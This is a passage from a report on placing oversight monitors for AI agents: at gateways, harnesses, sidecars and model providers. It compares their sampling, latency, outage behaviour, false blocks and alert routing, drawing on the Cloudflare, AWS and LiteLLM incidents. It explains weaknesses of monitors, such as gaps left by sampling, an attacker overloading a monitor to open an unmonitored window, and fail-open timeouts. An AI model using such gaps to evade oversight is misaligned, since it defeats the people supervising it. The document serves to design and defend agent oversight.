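Srikumar and Nguyen draw on a precedent from network security. Companies couldn't inspect all their traffic, so they used protocols such as NetFlow to record perhaps one packet in 1,000. Sampling works well for finding large or repeated patterns. For example, a machine that sends a million packets to an unusual address will appear in the sample about 1,000 times.

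A sample will probably miss a single damaging email. The example firm's agents take 10 harmful actions a day, so if it checked one action in 1,000, a harmful one would enter the sample about once every 100 days. Checking 5% would be much better, but the sample would still contain no harmful actions on 60% of days. With enough data, sampling can help the firm estimate how often its agents cause harm, but it can't prevent harm from the actions it leaves out.

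If the firm samples 5% of actions independently, it has a 0.25% chance of selecting both steps of a two-step violation, such as reading a sensitive file and then sending an email. If it samples 5% of whole traces, the chance is 5%, and the monitor also receives everything that happened between the two steps. Whole traces are easy to select in the harness, but a tool gateway can select them only if each call carries a session number identifying its trace.

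## How do the placements affect speed and reliability?

Checking fewer actions saves reviewers' time and can save agents' time too, because each blocking check delays the agent's next step. If the example firm's accounts agent makes 60 tool calls in sequence, a rule-based check that takes 20 milliseconds (ms) per call adds 1.2 seconds to the task, while an AI model that takes 800 ms per call adds 48 seconds.

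This delay matters more when someone is waiting for the answer. If the agent's model needs five seconds to plan each step, the task already takes five minutes, and an accountant who is doing something else won't notice an extra 48 seconds, or 16%. A customer waiting in a chat window for an answer that needs ten calls probably will notice an extra eight seconds.

Long tasks are also more likely to run into an unusually slow check. Suppose 1% of checks take far longer than the rest, perhaps because a server is restarting. An agent that makes 60 calls then has a 45% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>) of running into at least one. A firm comparing monitors should therefore ask how long the slowest 1% of checks take, as well as the average.

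### Queues at a shared gateway

A gateway that serves hundreds of agents can be slow even if each check is quick, because calls have to wait their turn. A simple formula from queueing theory gives the average time that a call spends at the gateway, waiting included:

average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of checks that the gateway can complete per second, and λ is the number of calls that arrive per second. For a gateway that can complete 100 checks a second, the results are:

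| Calls arriving per second | Average time per call | Added to a 60-call task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 1.2 seconds |
| 80 | 50 ms | 3 seconds |
| 95 | 200 ms | 12 seconds |
| 99 | 1 second | 1 minute |

Increasing traffic from 50 calls a second to 95 makes the delay ten times as long, even though the traffic less than doubles. The formula assumes a single queue and calls that arrive at random. A gateway with several servers would have shorter delays at moderate loads, but its delay would also rise steeply near full capacity. Agents' calls may come in larger bursts than the formula assumes, because scheduled jobs tend to start on the hour.

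The example firm's gateway receives about nine calls a second on average, or 28 if all the work falls within an eight-hour day. With a capacity of 100 calls a second, it would reach 95% load at the end of the month, when traffic would be 3.4 times the usual daytime level. All 320 agents would then slow down, including those that have nothing to do with the month-end accounts.

Monitors in separate harnesses can have separate queues, so a rush in the finance department wouldn't delay customer service. But each monitor then needs its own spare capacity, just as several small review teams need more staff in total than one pooled team.

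### How long real checks take

In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) measured the delay caused by several kinds of check. Their Sentinel Agent is a separate program that monitors messages between agents and reports to a Coordinator Agent, which can quarantine misbehaving agents. They tested its detection methods on a single laptop with 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks.

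| Method | Time per message | Attacks detected | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four text-matching rules | Under 0.04 ms for 95% of messages | 26% | 10% |
| Check for unusual behaviour, such as bursts of messages | At most 0.06 ms for 95% of messages | 6% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B, a small AI model | 5.6 seconds on average | 43% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 12B, a slightly larger one | 9.5 seconds on average | 84% | 11% |

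Nearly all the test conversations had only one message, so the behaviour check had little to analyse. The test was also hard for the rules, because Gosmar and Dahl deliberately included harmless messages containing the phrases the rules detect.

Over 60 calls, the rules would add about two thousandths of a second and Gemma would add nine and a half minutes. Reading all the traffic at the example firm's gateway with Gemma would require about 88 such laptops running around the clock. Data-centre chips would be much faster, so these figures are a poor guide to how a commercial monitor would perform. But the gap between rules and models is so wide that better hardware is unlikely to close it.

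Sending the message to a monitor seems to take little time by comparison. Gosmar and Dahl cite a measurement in which the protocol for passing messages between agents added about 7.2 ms per handoff, or 0.11% of total running time. A gateway that also checks credentials and writes logs would add more. Even so, changing the detection method will probably speed up checks more than moving the monitor between the gateway and the harness.

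A model provider can run a classifier while the model is still writing its response, so part of the check adds no delay. A tool gateway can't start checking until the harness has sent it the complete call.

### Checking before, after or both

Gosmar and Dahl compare blocking checks ("pre-validation") with after-the-fact checks ("passive listening"). They also describe a hybrid, in which a blocking check stops the most serious threats while a passive one examines what gets through and flags lesser problems.

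They recommend pre-validation for fields such as finance and healthcare, passive listening where speed matters more than prevention, and the hybrid for general use. These recommendations are judgments, since the experiment tested only detection by a passive listener. They concluded that a model on the laptop could read every message passively but was too slow to block interactive traffic.

Passive listening delays the alert instead of the agent. An average agent at the example firm acts about once every 35 seconds, so a 9.5-second check would usually finish before the agent's next action. But an agent stuck in a loop at ten calls a second would take 95 more actions before the check finished.

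The alert comes even later if the monitor can't keep up. If ten messages arrive each second and the monitor reads nine, the backlog grows by 3,600 messages an hour. After eight hours, a new message waits 53 minutes to be checked. The agents would keep working at full speed, so the firm would notice the delay only if it tracked the age of the oldest unread message.

Blocking only risky actions until they are checked can avoid most of the delay. Suppose the firm uses the 800 ms model for blocking checks on the risky 5% of its actions, such as payments, and checks everything else afterwards. A typical 60-call task would then contain three blocking checks, adding 2.4 seconds instead of 48.

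The two kinds of check also work better together if they share a record. When an agent reads a sensitive file and then emails a stranger, only the email is irreversible. A blocking check on the email can catch the violation if the passive monitor has already recorded that the agent read the file. If the monitor is an hour behind, the blocking check may miss the violation because the email looks ordinary on its own.

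The firm could also put a fast check in front of the slow one, but that saves time only if the fast check can clear harmless calls. Gosmar and Dahl let two precise rules flag attacks without the model. The rules flagged 89 of the 1,000 messages, and the model had to read the other 911. Since nearly all of a real agent's calls are harmless, rules that recognise only attacks would hardly speed it up. If a 20 ms screen cleared 95% of calls and the 800 ms model checked the rest, the checks would add an average of 3.6 seconds to a 60-call task.

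### When the monitor is down

Availability is the share of the time that a service works. If the firm's gateway and its expense system each have 99.9% availability and fail independently, an agent that needs both can work 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999). An agent that needs five such services can work 99.5% of the time, which leaves about 44 hours a year when it can't finish a task.

A monitor with 99.9% availability is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If the gateway's monitor fails closed, all 320 agents stop for those hours, and about 290,000 actions have to wait. If it fails open, those actions go ahead unchecked.

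If outages come at random, failing open leaves few harmful actions unchecked. At the rate of ten harmful actions per million in the earlier staffing example, about three of the 290,000 unchecked actions would be harmful, compared with about 2,900 harmful actions that reach the gateway in a year. But an attacker who can overload the monitor can choose when the unmonitored period starts.

Failing closed can weaken security too. After a large outage in November 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for firms to ask themselves, including whether people had moved work to personal devices or unapproved online services, and whether these workarounds had become permanent. If the example firm's gateway stops for an afternoon, some employees may set up agents on their own computers to meet a deadline, and those agents may stay there after the gateway comes back.

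The firm can make different choices for different actions. If it fails closed for the risky 5% and open for the rest, about 15,000 actions a year have to wait. The others go ahead, and the monitor can check them once it is working again, provided the harness kept a record. This is probably the best policy for most firms, although it needs a reliable way to identify the risky actions while the monitor is down.

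It also works only if the monitor is separate from the gateway. If the gateway crashes, nothing is left to forward the calls, so the agents stop regardless of the policy. The firm could give the harnesses a second route to the tools, but then it would have to secure that route too.

When a monitor in a harness fails, it affects only that deployment. If the firm has 50 deployments and each monitor has 99.9% availability, each deployment loses the same 8.8 hours a year as it would behind a gateway, but the outages happen at different times, so the firm is unlikely to lose every deployment at once. However, at least one monitor is down about 5% of the time, or 18 days a year in total, and somebody has to notice and repair each failure. If all 50 monitors call the same model API, they'll also all fail when it does.

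### Two large outages

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, a fault in one of its security checks stopped much of this traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

The check scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a file that lists the features its model should consider. Cloudflare updates the file every few minutes to respond quickly to new attacks. That morning, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates. The software normally used about 60 features and could handle 200, but the duplicates pushed the file past that limit. Cloudflare's systems sent the oversized file to every machine on the network.

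The effect depended on the customer's software and settings:

- On Cloudflare's newer proxy, the bot check crashed and visitors received error pages. In effect the check failed closed, though Cloudflare hadn't intended it to.
- On the older proxy, traffic kept flowing, but every request received a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors.
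- Customers on the older proxy who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

A gateway may therefore not behave in an outage as its operator's policy says it should. A firm that wants its gateway to fail open should test it both with the monitor switched off and with a broken rules file.

The fault was also hard to diagnose. For a while the system alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network recovered and failed again, and the team at first suspected an attack. Many customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page relied on services that were failing. An operator would have the same problem if it had to log in through its gateway to repair it.

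Cloudflare first reported that core traffic was largely back to normal after about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) later said the failure lasted two hours and ten minutes, in "Code Orange: Fail Small", its plan for preventing such outages.

AWS had a longer outage a month earlier, which began in one region, Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates it from 11:48 pm on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 pm the next day, Pacific time. According to InfoQ (2025), a hidden defect in the system that manages network addresses left other software unable to find DynamoDB, a database service. Other AWS services that relied on it then had problems too. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that thousands of websites and apps crashed or worked poorly.

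The AWS event lasted over 14 hours, which is more downtime than 99.9% availability allows in a year and a half. Downtime tends to come in long outages like this one, so a firm can meet its yearly target for several years and then miss it badly.

Spreading monitors across many harnesses may not protect a firm from an outage like this one. If the example firm had run all 50 monitors in Northern Virginia, one regional fault could have stopped them all. A spare gateway in the same region might not have helped either. The outage affected the launch of new rented servers, according to InfoQ, so a firm that planned to start its spare only in an emergency might have been unable to do so.

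These cases are analogies, because neither company's fault was in an agent gateway. Cloudflare's is a close one, though, because the component that failed was a machine-learning check on traffic passing through a shared proxy.

### A compromised gateway

A compromised gateway can be harder to notice than an outage because it can keep forwarding calls as usual while leaking the credentials it holds.

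Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* describes LiteLLM as an open-source library that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface. Firms also use it as a gateway, to manage API keys and costs in one place. On 24 March 2026, attackers used PyPI, the public catalogue from which developers install Python software, to publish two versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole credentials.

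LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at two hours and 32 minutes, and reports more than 119,000 downloads. The download count fits the longer period better, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700.

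Many of those downloads were automatic. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Firms that used LiteLLM's official gateway image were unaffected because it specifies the exact version of each component. Two firms with the same gateway could therefore have had very different outcomes because of one installation setting.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the attackers got in through Trivy, an already compromised scanner that the company used to check its software for weaknesses before each release. LiteLLM hadn't fixed which version of Trivy it used, and the scanner ran in the same environment as long-lived passwords for publishing new releases.

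The number of victims is uncertain. Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The company said it was one of thousands affected (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

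*LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security company SOCRadar, found possible exposure at more than 2,500 organisations. That figure is not a count of confirmed breaches, and it mostly reflects the attack on Trivy, because 95% of the organisations in the records SOCRadar analysed had lost data before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared.

The case illustrates a security trade-off for the example firm. If only the gateway holds the password to the expense system, agents can't bypass the gateway, but anyone who compromises it gets that password and those for every other tool behind it. The firm can reduce the damage by giving the gateway credentials that expire quickly and permit only what its agents need.

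Harness monitors would spread the credentials more widely but might not spread the risk. SOCRadar notes that several popular frameworks for building agents install LiteLLM as a component, so a firm could have had the malicious version in many harnesses without choosing to use it.

Updating the gateway involves a similar conflict. PyPI suggests waiting, for instance three days, before installing any new release, which would have kept the March versions out. But a month later, The Hacker News (2026) reported that within 36 hours of a different LiteLLM flaw becoming public, attackers had exploited it, which could give them access to the credentials the gateway manages. A firm that waited three days for every update would have installed the fix too late. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with a scanner for known flaws, so that urgent security updates can skip the wait.

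### Work that a monitor wrongly stops

Monitors can interrupt agents even when they work as designed. If a blocking check wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless calls, it has a 5.8% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>60</sup>) of interrupting a 60-call task at least once.

| Harmless calls wrongly blocked | 60-call tasks interrupted |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.05% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 0.4% | 21% |

If all the traffic at the example firm's gateway came from 60-call tasks, the agents would perform about 13,300 tasks a day, and a 0.1% false-block rate would interrupt nearly 800 of them. Some interruptions require only a retry. Others leave an agent waiting overnight for someone to approve a call, or leave a job half done, for example with the old supplier record deleted and the new one not yet saved. Limiting blocking to the risky 5% of actions would cut the share of interrupted tasks to about 0.3%, if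 the false-block rate stayed the same.

False blocks also affect some kinds of use more than others. All 50 harmless messages that Gosmar and Dahl's rules flagged contained phrases that the rules look for, and the test set included people quoting an attack to discuss it. In a separate test on longer conversations, their behaviour check flagged all 25 conversations in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question. An agent that retries a failed call could trigger the same check.

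A low average rate of wrongful blocks can therefore hide a service that is almost unusable for a few customers. Suppose a model provider wrongly blocks 0.05% of all requests, and all of those requests come from the 1% of customers who do security research. It would then wrongly block 5% of their requests, and about 95% of their 60-call tasks would be blocked at least once.

A provider can send a suspicious request to another model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic can with some requests to Fable 5. The agent can then continue, which is usually better than stopping. But if the other model is weaker, one poor answer in the middle of a long task can lead to mistakes much later. Deployers should record which model gave each response so that investigators can trace these mistakes. They should also test whether their agents still work acceptably with the substitute model.

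Adding monitors usually adds false blocks. When Gosmar and Dahl let either the rules or Gemma flag a message, the rules caught no attack that Gemma had missed, and the number of harmless messages flagged rose from 57 to 84. Adding the rules and the behaviour check to Qwen3, the weaker detector, raised the number of attacks caught from 217 to 276 but also caused 47 more false alarms.

### How far a bad rule spreads

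Suppose somebody writes a rule meant to stop agents from leaking customer lists, and it mistakenly blocks every email with a spreadsheet attached. How many agents it affects depends on where the rule is:

| Location of the rule | Agents it can affect | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| One harness, if the 400 agents form 50 equal deployments | 8 | The team that runs the deployment |
| The firm's gateway | 320 | The firm's security staff |
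| A model provider with a thousand customers like the firm | Up to 400,000 | The provider |

A customer can remove a bad rule from its own gateway within minutes. If the model provider set the rule, the customer can only report the problem, reword its requests or switch to another model. A compute provider seldom blocks single actions, so it is more likely to err by suspending a server or account.

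Widespread mistakes have the advantage of being found quickly. In Cloudflare's November outage, an automated test detected the problem three minutes after customers' traffic began to fail. A bad rule in one small deployment might stop the eight agents from sending their spreadsheets for two weeks before anyone noticed, causing 112 agent-days of faulty work. The same rule at the gateway would cause 40 agent-days if someone removed it after three hours. A firm with monitors in many harnesses therefore needs to track how often each monitor blocks an action, or it may lose much of the benefit of keeping mistakes small.

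A new rule that accidentally lets leaks through is harder to find than one that blocks legitimate work at any placement, because employees won't report a problem that doesn't interrupt their work.

### What the remedies cost

**Redundant instances.** Two gateways that each have 99.9% availability and fail independently would be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. In practice, some faults affect both. If 10% of one gateway's outages also stop the other, the firm loses about 53 minutes a year, almost all of it from shared faults. The firm can reduce shared faults by putting the gateways in different regions and not updating both at once. It has to pay for a second gateway that is idle most of the time and test regularly that traffic switches to it when the first fails.

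**Time limits.** The firm could abandon any check that takes longer than a second, so that checks add at most a minute to a 60-call task. It must then either let the unchecked call through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). If 1% of the gateway's checks exceed the limit, failing open lets 8,000 unchecked actions through each day, while failing closed stops 45% of 60-call tasks at least once. Failing open may also let through the calls that most need checking, since long and complicated calls tend to take a monitor longest.

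A staged rollout applies a new rule to a small share of the traffic first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the firm tries a rule on 1% of its gateway's calls for an hour, and the rule wrongly blocks 2% of them. About seven of the 333 calls would fail, compared with fewer than one at a normal false-block rate. If the rule applied to all the traffic, it would wrongly block nearly 700 calls in that hour.

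Gradual rollouts delay protection. Cloudflare had sound reasons to distribute its bot file quickly, since attackers change their methods quickly. On 5 December 2025 it had another outage while responding to a serious vulnerability in widely used web software. According to Cyber Daily, Cloudflare switched off an internal testing tool as part of that response. The change went out worldwide without a gradual rollout and triggered a bug in the older proxy. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for 28% of its web traffic. Operators could probably run even an urgent rule on a small share of traffic for ten minutes before releasing it everywhere.

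A firm can also try out a new monitor without interrupting anyone by running it after the fact and recording what it would have blocked. The results help the firm choose a threshold. Gosmar and Dahl adjusted Qwen3's threshold using about half of their messages. On the rest, detection rose from 40% to 69%, and false alarms rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. But the new monitor prevents nothing during the trial, and a week without problems won't reveal a rule that misfires only at the end of the month.

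**Appeals.** Some false blocks will remain, so users need a way to appeal them. A 0.1% false-block rate would produce 800 false blocks a day at the gateway. If employees spend five minutes on each, the firm loses about 67 hours of work a day. Letting them override a block with one click would save most of that time, but it would also help the clerk who is collecting colleagues' home addresses. The firm could allow one-click overrides for actions it can undo and require a second person to approve the rest, though an urgent payment might then have to wait until that person is free.

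## How can the placements be combined?

A firm can divide oversight between placements. Fast, simple checks suit a monitor close to the agent, where they add little delay and a fault in the monitor affects only one deployment. Limits on total spending and searches for patterns need records from many agents. A common design therefore puts a small proxy beside each agent and connects all the proxies to a central service.

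### A sidecar beside each agent

Engineers call the small proxy a sidecar. It runs as a separate program on the agent's machine, and the agent's network traffic passes through it. Companies already use sidecars with ordinary software in a service mesh, where proxies beside many services enforce rules from a common source.

Suppose the example firm gives its expense agent a sidecar:

1. The harness sends a call to the expense system. A network rule lets the agent's traffic leave the machine only through the sidecar.
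2. The sidecar checks the call against its own copy of the firm's rules, such as a list of permitted tools and a limit of 100 calls a minute. If the call breaks a rule, the sidecar refuses it immediately.
3. If the call is risky, such as a payment, the sidecar asks the central service for a decision and waits.
4. The sidecar sends the call to the expense system and a record of it to the central service.
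5. The central service adds up spending, compares agents' records and sends the sidecars new rules.

Only records reach the central service in this version, so routine calls continue if that service fails. A sidecar can instead forward the calls themselves to a central gateway. The gateway can then inspect every call, but all 320 agents depend on it again.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) divides the work in a similar way, with a control plane that manages policy and sidecars that enforce it. Because sidecars run outside the agents, a firm can use the same ones with different models and frameworks without modifying any agent. It can also put a sidecar in front of protected data. This would help the example firm with purchased software that it can't inspect but that may need its customer database.

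Shared limits are harder to enforce from many places at once. Suppose the firm wants its 320 agents to send no more than 10,000 emails a day in total to outsiders. If each sidecar checked with the central service before every email, the limit would be exact, but every email would have to wait for a reply. The central service could instead issue permissions in blocks of ten, which cuts the number of requests to about 1,000. The agents still couldn't exceed the limit, but a busy agent could be refused when the firm had sent only about 7,100 emails, because each of the other 319 sidecars might hold nine unused permissions. With blocks of two, that 7,100 rises to about 9,700, but the sidecars make 5,000 requests.

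A firm could also run the checks inside the agent's own process. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit does this with a software library that works with agents in several programming languages. *AgentKernel* (2026) objects that the library can't guarantee that every action passes a check, because it shares memory with the agent. The objection is sound, though it also helps the paper's case for its own system, which enforces rules from underneath the agent. The paper accepts that the toolkit could run on top of that system, combining the toolkit's detailed rules with stronger enforcement.

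Whether a sidecar is compulsory affects how a firm should read its log. If a network rule forces all of the expense agent's traffic through the sidecar, and the log contains no outside emails for Tuesday, the agent sent none over the network. If the sidecar is optional, the agent may have sent emails that the sidecar didn't record. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends treating any channel without monitoring as unknown. It also suggests combining sidecars with records from services that the firm runs itself, because a service such as the expense system can record exactly what a request did.

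A sidecar that reads only network traffic misses much of what a gateway misses, such as changes to local files. For deployments where context matters, the firm can have the harness report its events to the sidecar, which then acts as a harness monitor. Gosmar and Dahl describe a hybrid of a proxy, sidecars and passive listeners. The listeners have the broadest view of the system, so they are suited to detecting collusion.

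### What six cyber agencies recommend

The most authoritative advice on combining these controls is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA and five other agencies released on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want overlapping controls instead of reliance on one mechanism. Their recommendations cover several places:

- **Entry and exit points.** Organisations should apply controls to user inputs, tool calls, data preparation and model inference.
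- **Before a task.** A second agent should check new tasks against policy.
- **During a task.** Several independent monitors should compare agents' reports with system logs. Unexpected behaviour should automatically reduce an agent's permissions.
- **Logs.** Agents should have no write access to them, and any request to delete a log should wait for a person's approval.
- **Each request.** A central service should verify the agent's identity and authority every time.

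Two layers are particularly useful for comparing an agent's reports with the logs. If the expense agent tells an employee that it has filed a claim but the expense system has no record of one, something has gone wrong, even if every call looked harmless.

The last recommendation conflicts with using a sidecar that decides from its own copy of the rules. If sidecars fetch new rules every five minutes, an average agent could take about nine more actions after the firm withdrew the agent's permissions. An agent stuck in a loop could take 500, even with a limit of 100 calls a minute. A reasonable compromise is to check every risky action with the central service and let sidecars decide the rest, though this is less than the agencies recommend.

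The guidance doesn't rank the placements or estimate what its long list of measures would cost. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The example firm's agents make payments, which already goes beyond that advice.

### Identifiers that travel with each request

Records from several layers are useful together only if an investigator can match them. Suppose the firm's bank questions a payment. The gateway has a record of the call, and the model provider may have the reasoning behind it. Without a common identifier, the investigator has to match the two records by time. The gateway receives about nine calls a second, so if the two clocks differ by ten seconds, about 90 calls could be the right one.

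A website that wants to count visits from agents needs only an identifier showing that some agent was involved, but an investigation needs one that refers to a particular agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that the agent card could also record whether a person or another agent started the agent.

Anyone can copy a plain label, so Chan and colleagues think unique identifiers may need cryptographic proof. The six agencies want agents to supply fresh proof before every privileged call. When one agent delegates work to another, the agencies also want a record of who granted which permission and when it expires.

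Some schemes for identifying agents were in use by 2026, but they cover only part of the path. According to *AgentKernel*, the AgentMesh software uses a sidecar to give agents an identity under SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, which helps within a company's own systems. On the open web, a website can use ChatGPT Agent's cryptographic signature to confirm which product is calling, but the signature doesn't necessarily identify the user.

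### The state of the shared trace format

An identifier is easier to follow if every layer records it under the same name. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, has made the leading attempt at a common vocabulary. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's name, version and unique identifier, the conversation it belongs to, and the model it uses.

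The conventions are not yet stable. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. In May, Greptime (2026) found no public timetable for a stable version, and the monthly headlines in Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* mention none up to October. All three sources come from companies that sell products for handling such records, but these companies have little reason to understate the standard's progress.

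OpenTelemetry's field names may still change, and the project says existing software should keep using its old version of them by default. A sidecar and a gateway from different vendors could therefore use different names for the same fact. Wang advises firms to keep to one version and test it with their other software.

A trace can also follow the conventions and still be a poor record for oversight:

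- The agent's identifier is mandatory only "if applicable", and the conversation's only when available.
- The text of prompts and responses is optional, and software leaves it out unless someone turns it on. This protects privacy, but a monitor that receives only the default fields can't check what the agent wrote.
- The field for the model provider may name the wrong company, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format. An investigator should check the model's name and the server's address before sending anyone an alert.

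The conventions for MCP may be the most useful part for a mixed design. They let the harness pass a trace number to the MCP server, so the investigator at the example firm could match the two records directly. Wang notes that the conventions also provide a standard place for an evaluator's score and explanation, and a monitor's verdict could be stored there. The firm can use either feature only once its software supports it.

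### Who acts on an alert, and who answers for a missed one

A detailed trace won't stop an agent unless an alert reaches somebody with the power to act. The six agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors, but they don't set out a route for alerts between a deployer, its model provider and its cloud. These companies have to agree on one, preferably in their contracts. A workable division would be:

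| Party | What it can stop | What it should do with an alert | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | One agent | Stop the agent, investigate, and warn anyone affected | Harm its agents cause, and alerts its staff ignored |
| Model provider | Requests or an account | Tell the deployer, and act alone if the deployer is silent or under suspicion | Running the checks it promised and passing on the results |
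| Compute provider | A server or an account | Tell the customer, and stop the server if the customer doesn't act | Responding to credible reports within an agreed time |
| Tool provider | Calls to its tool | Hold the call and contact the deployer | Accepting calls that break its own rules |

This is a proposal for contracts, and a court might divide liability differently. Its main advantage is that a deployer that misses an alert can't blame the model provider if the provider delivered it on time. If the provider's monitor had stopped working, the deployer would still owe an explanation to the people its agent harmed, but it could make a claim against the provider.

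The parties also need to agree on how severity determines the response. *AAGATE* (2025), a design for a governance platform, gives two examples that start with similar scores, 9.4 and 9.3, on a standard scale for software flaws. The first, an agent misusing a tool, also scores high on risks specific to agents, so the platform isolates the agent, revokes its access and opens a top-priority incident. The second, a software supply chain problem, has little agent-specific risk, so the platform tracks it, arranges a fix and notifies the owner.

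After a serious alert at the example firm, the model provider could contact the firm's on-call staff and suspend the agent's API key if nobody responded within 30 minutes. Each agent would need its own key so that the provider could stop one without stopping others. The alert should also go to someone outside the team that runs the agent, since a member of that team may be misusing it.

Alerts should also go into a shared, searchable record. With such a record, the leaders of OpenAI's July response might have learned about the message board that another team had noticed in May.

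### Banks and websites that admit only identified agents

The arrangements above depend on the deployer's cooperation. Tool and service providers can act without it, because an agent needs their permission to do much of its work. Chan and colleagues propose that these providers require measures such as identifiers before granting access. A bank could accept payment requests only from agents of deployers it trusts, and check that each agent's identifier confirms permission to make payments. This works equally for an agent running on a hosted model and one running on an open-weight model at home.

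One objection is that an agent could impersonate a person, either by using the bank's website as a person would or by presenting forged or stolen identity documents. Chan and colleagues suggest tests that distinguish people from software, but these would have to keep working as agents improve. False alarms are also a problem, since a test that wrongly stops 1% of people would turn away 10,000 in every million.

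Requiring proof of identity only for high-risk actions, such as a large transfer, would inconvenience far fewer people, but it would reveal who those people are. Chan and colleagues leave open how people could prove that they are human without disclosing their identity.

The other objection is market power. If banks and popular websites admitted only agents from certified deployers, users would have little choice but to use those deployers, even if the deployers kept excessive logs or didn't support a user's language. A few large companies could become harder to avoid, and a failure at one of them would affect more people.

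Chan and colleagues consider several ways to reduce this risk:

- An independent body could certify identifiers free of charge, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt does for secure websites.
- Only dangerous services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, would require identifiers.
- Services would admit agents without identifiers, but courts or regulators would treat users who had adopted such measures more leniently if something went wrong.

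Free certificates would help small developers, but a certificate issued automatically to anyone who applies gives a bank little assurance that an agent is safe. It would mainly help the bank find out whom to contact after a problem. For high-risk services, the bank would still need evidence about the agent's permissions and testing, and someone would have to pay for checking that evidence.

### The example firm's choice

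The example firm has 40 deployments behind its gateway. Suppose eight of them make most of its payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The firm should keep the gateway and add monitors where they are most useful:

| Layer | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Make it compulsory on the firm's own servers, with rules, spending limits and logs | It already carries 80% of actions, and its load is light enough to keep delays short |
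| Sidecars | Install them in the eight risky deployments, with the harness reporting events to them | At 20 days each, this takes 160 days of work instead of 800, and context matters most here |
| Staff computers | Move agents that need company data to the gateway, and let only the gateway hold the passwords | A better monitor elsewhere can't detect what these agents do |
| Purchased software | Require logs, alerts and an identifier for the firm's traffic in the contract | The vendor runs the harness |
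| Model provider | Accept its alerts, with two named recipients at the firm | It may recognise an attack that is also affecting other customers |
| Cloud | Keep agents in a separate account from the website and payroll | Suspending the agents would then leave the rest of the business running |

The firm should start with the staff computers and the vendors' contracts, because they account for the 20% of actions that its own monitors can't observe. Changing the contracts may have to wait until the next renewal, but in the meantime the firm can restrict what data each product can reach.

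The firm doesn't need sidecars in the other 32 deployments yet, because they would mostly repeat the gateway's checks and would add more software to update. If a random sample of traces showed serious problems in one of those deployments, the firm should install a sidecar there next.

### A small company with one hosted agent

A hypothetical veterinary clinic with 12 staff uses one hosted agent to answer emails, move appointments and issue refunds. The vendor runs the harness, and the agent takes 2,000 actions a day. At the example firm's rate of ten harmful actions per million, the agent would take one about every 50 days.

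The clinic should rely on limits in its own tools and on the vendor's monitoring. In an afternoon, it can set up a separate account for the agent in the payment system, with a limit of $50 per refund and $500 a day, and no access to bank details. The clinic can then lose at most $500 a day through refunds, even if every monitor fails.

The vendor's monitoring comes next, because only the vendor has the full trace. Before buying the product, the clinic should check that it can read the agent's log, require approval for unusual actions and switch the agent off. Many products in the AI Agent Index would probably fail this test. The contract should require the vendor to pass on alerts from its model provider, because the clinic has no relationship with that provider.

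One person at the clinic, with a deputy for holidays, receives the alerts and reviews every refund. They also review 20 random conversations a week, which takes an hour at three minutes each. A gateway or a sidecar would not be worth installing, because the clinic has no other agents to compare this one with and nobody on its staff could maintain the software.

### A public authority facing uncooperative deployers

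The fraudsters a financial regulator is most concerned about may run open-weight models on rented servers or at home, and they won't install a monitor that reports them. Rules for gateways and harnesses would therefore apply mainly to companies that already cooperate.

The regulator should begin with banks, because a fraudster's agent eventually has to move money. It could require banks to verify the account holder before risky actions, such as a first large payment to a new recipient. The check would apply whether a person or an agent makes the request, so banks wouldn't have to recognise disguised agents. For ordinary payments through an API, banks could ask for an identifier that any deployer can obtain cheaply, to limit the harm to competition.

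Second, the regulator should ask compute providers to verify customers' identities, keep account records and staff a contact point that can stop a single server after a credible report. It shouldn't ask them to inspect every customer's work, because that would expose many innocent customers. The regulator's own access to identifiable records should require independent approval.

Model providers are a useful third source, since some fraudsters will use hosted models for convenience. The regulator could ask providers to report serious cases and share warning signs with banks. These reports would cover less of the fraud that uses open-weight models, so the regulator shouldn't treat a fall in reports as a fall in fraud.

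These measures can still miss an agent that runs on a private machine and uses stolen logins. Detection then depends on the organisation under attack, as it first did at Hugging Face. The regulator should therefore also set security standards for banks and test whether the banks meet them.
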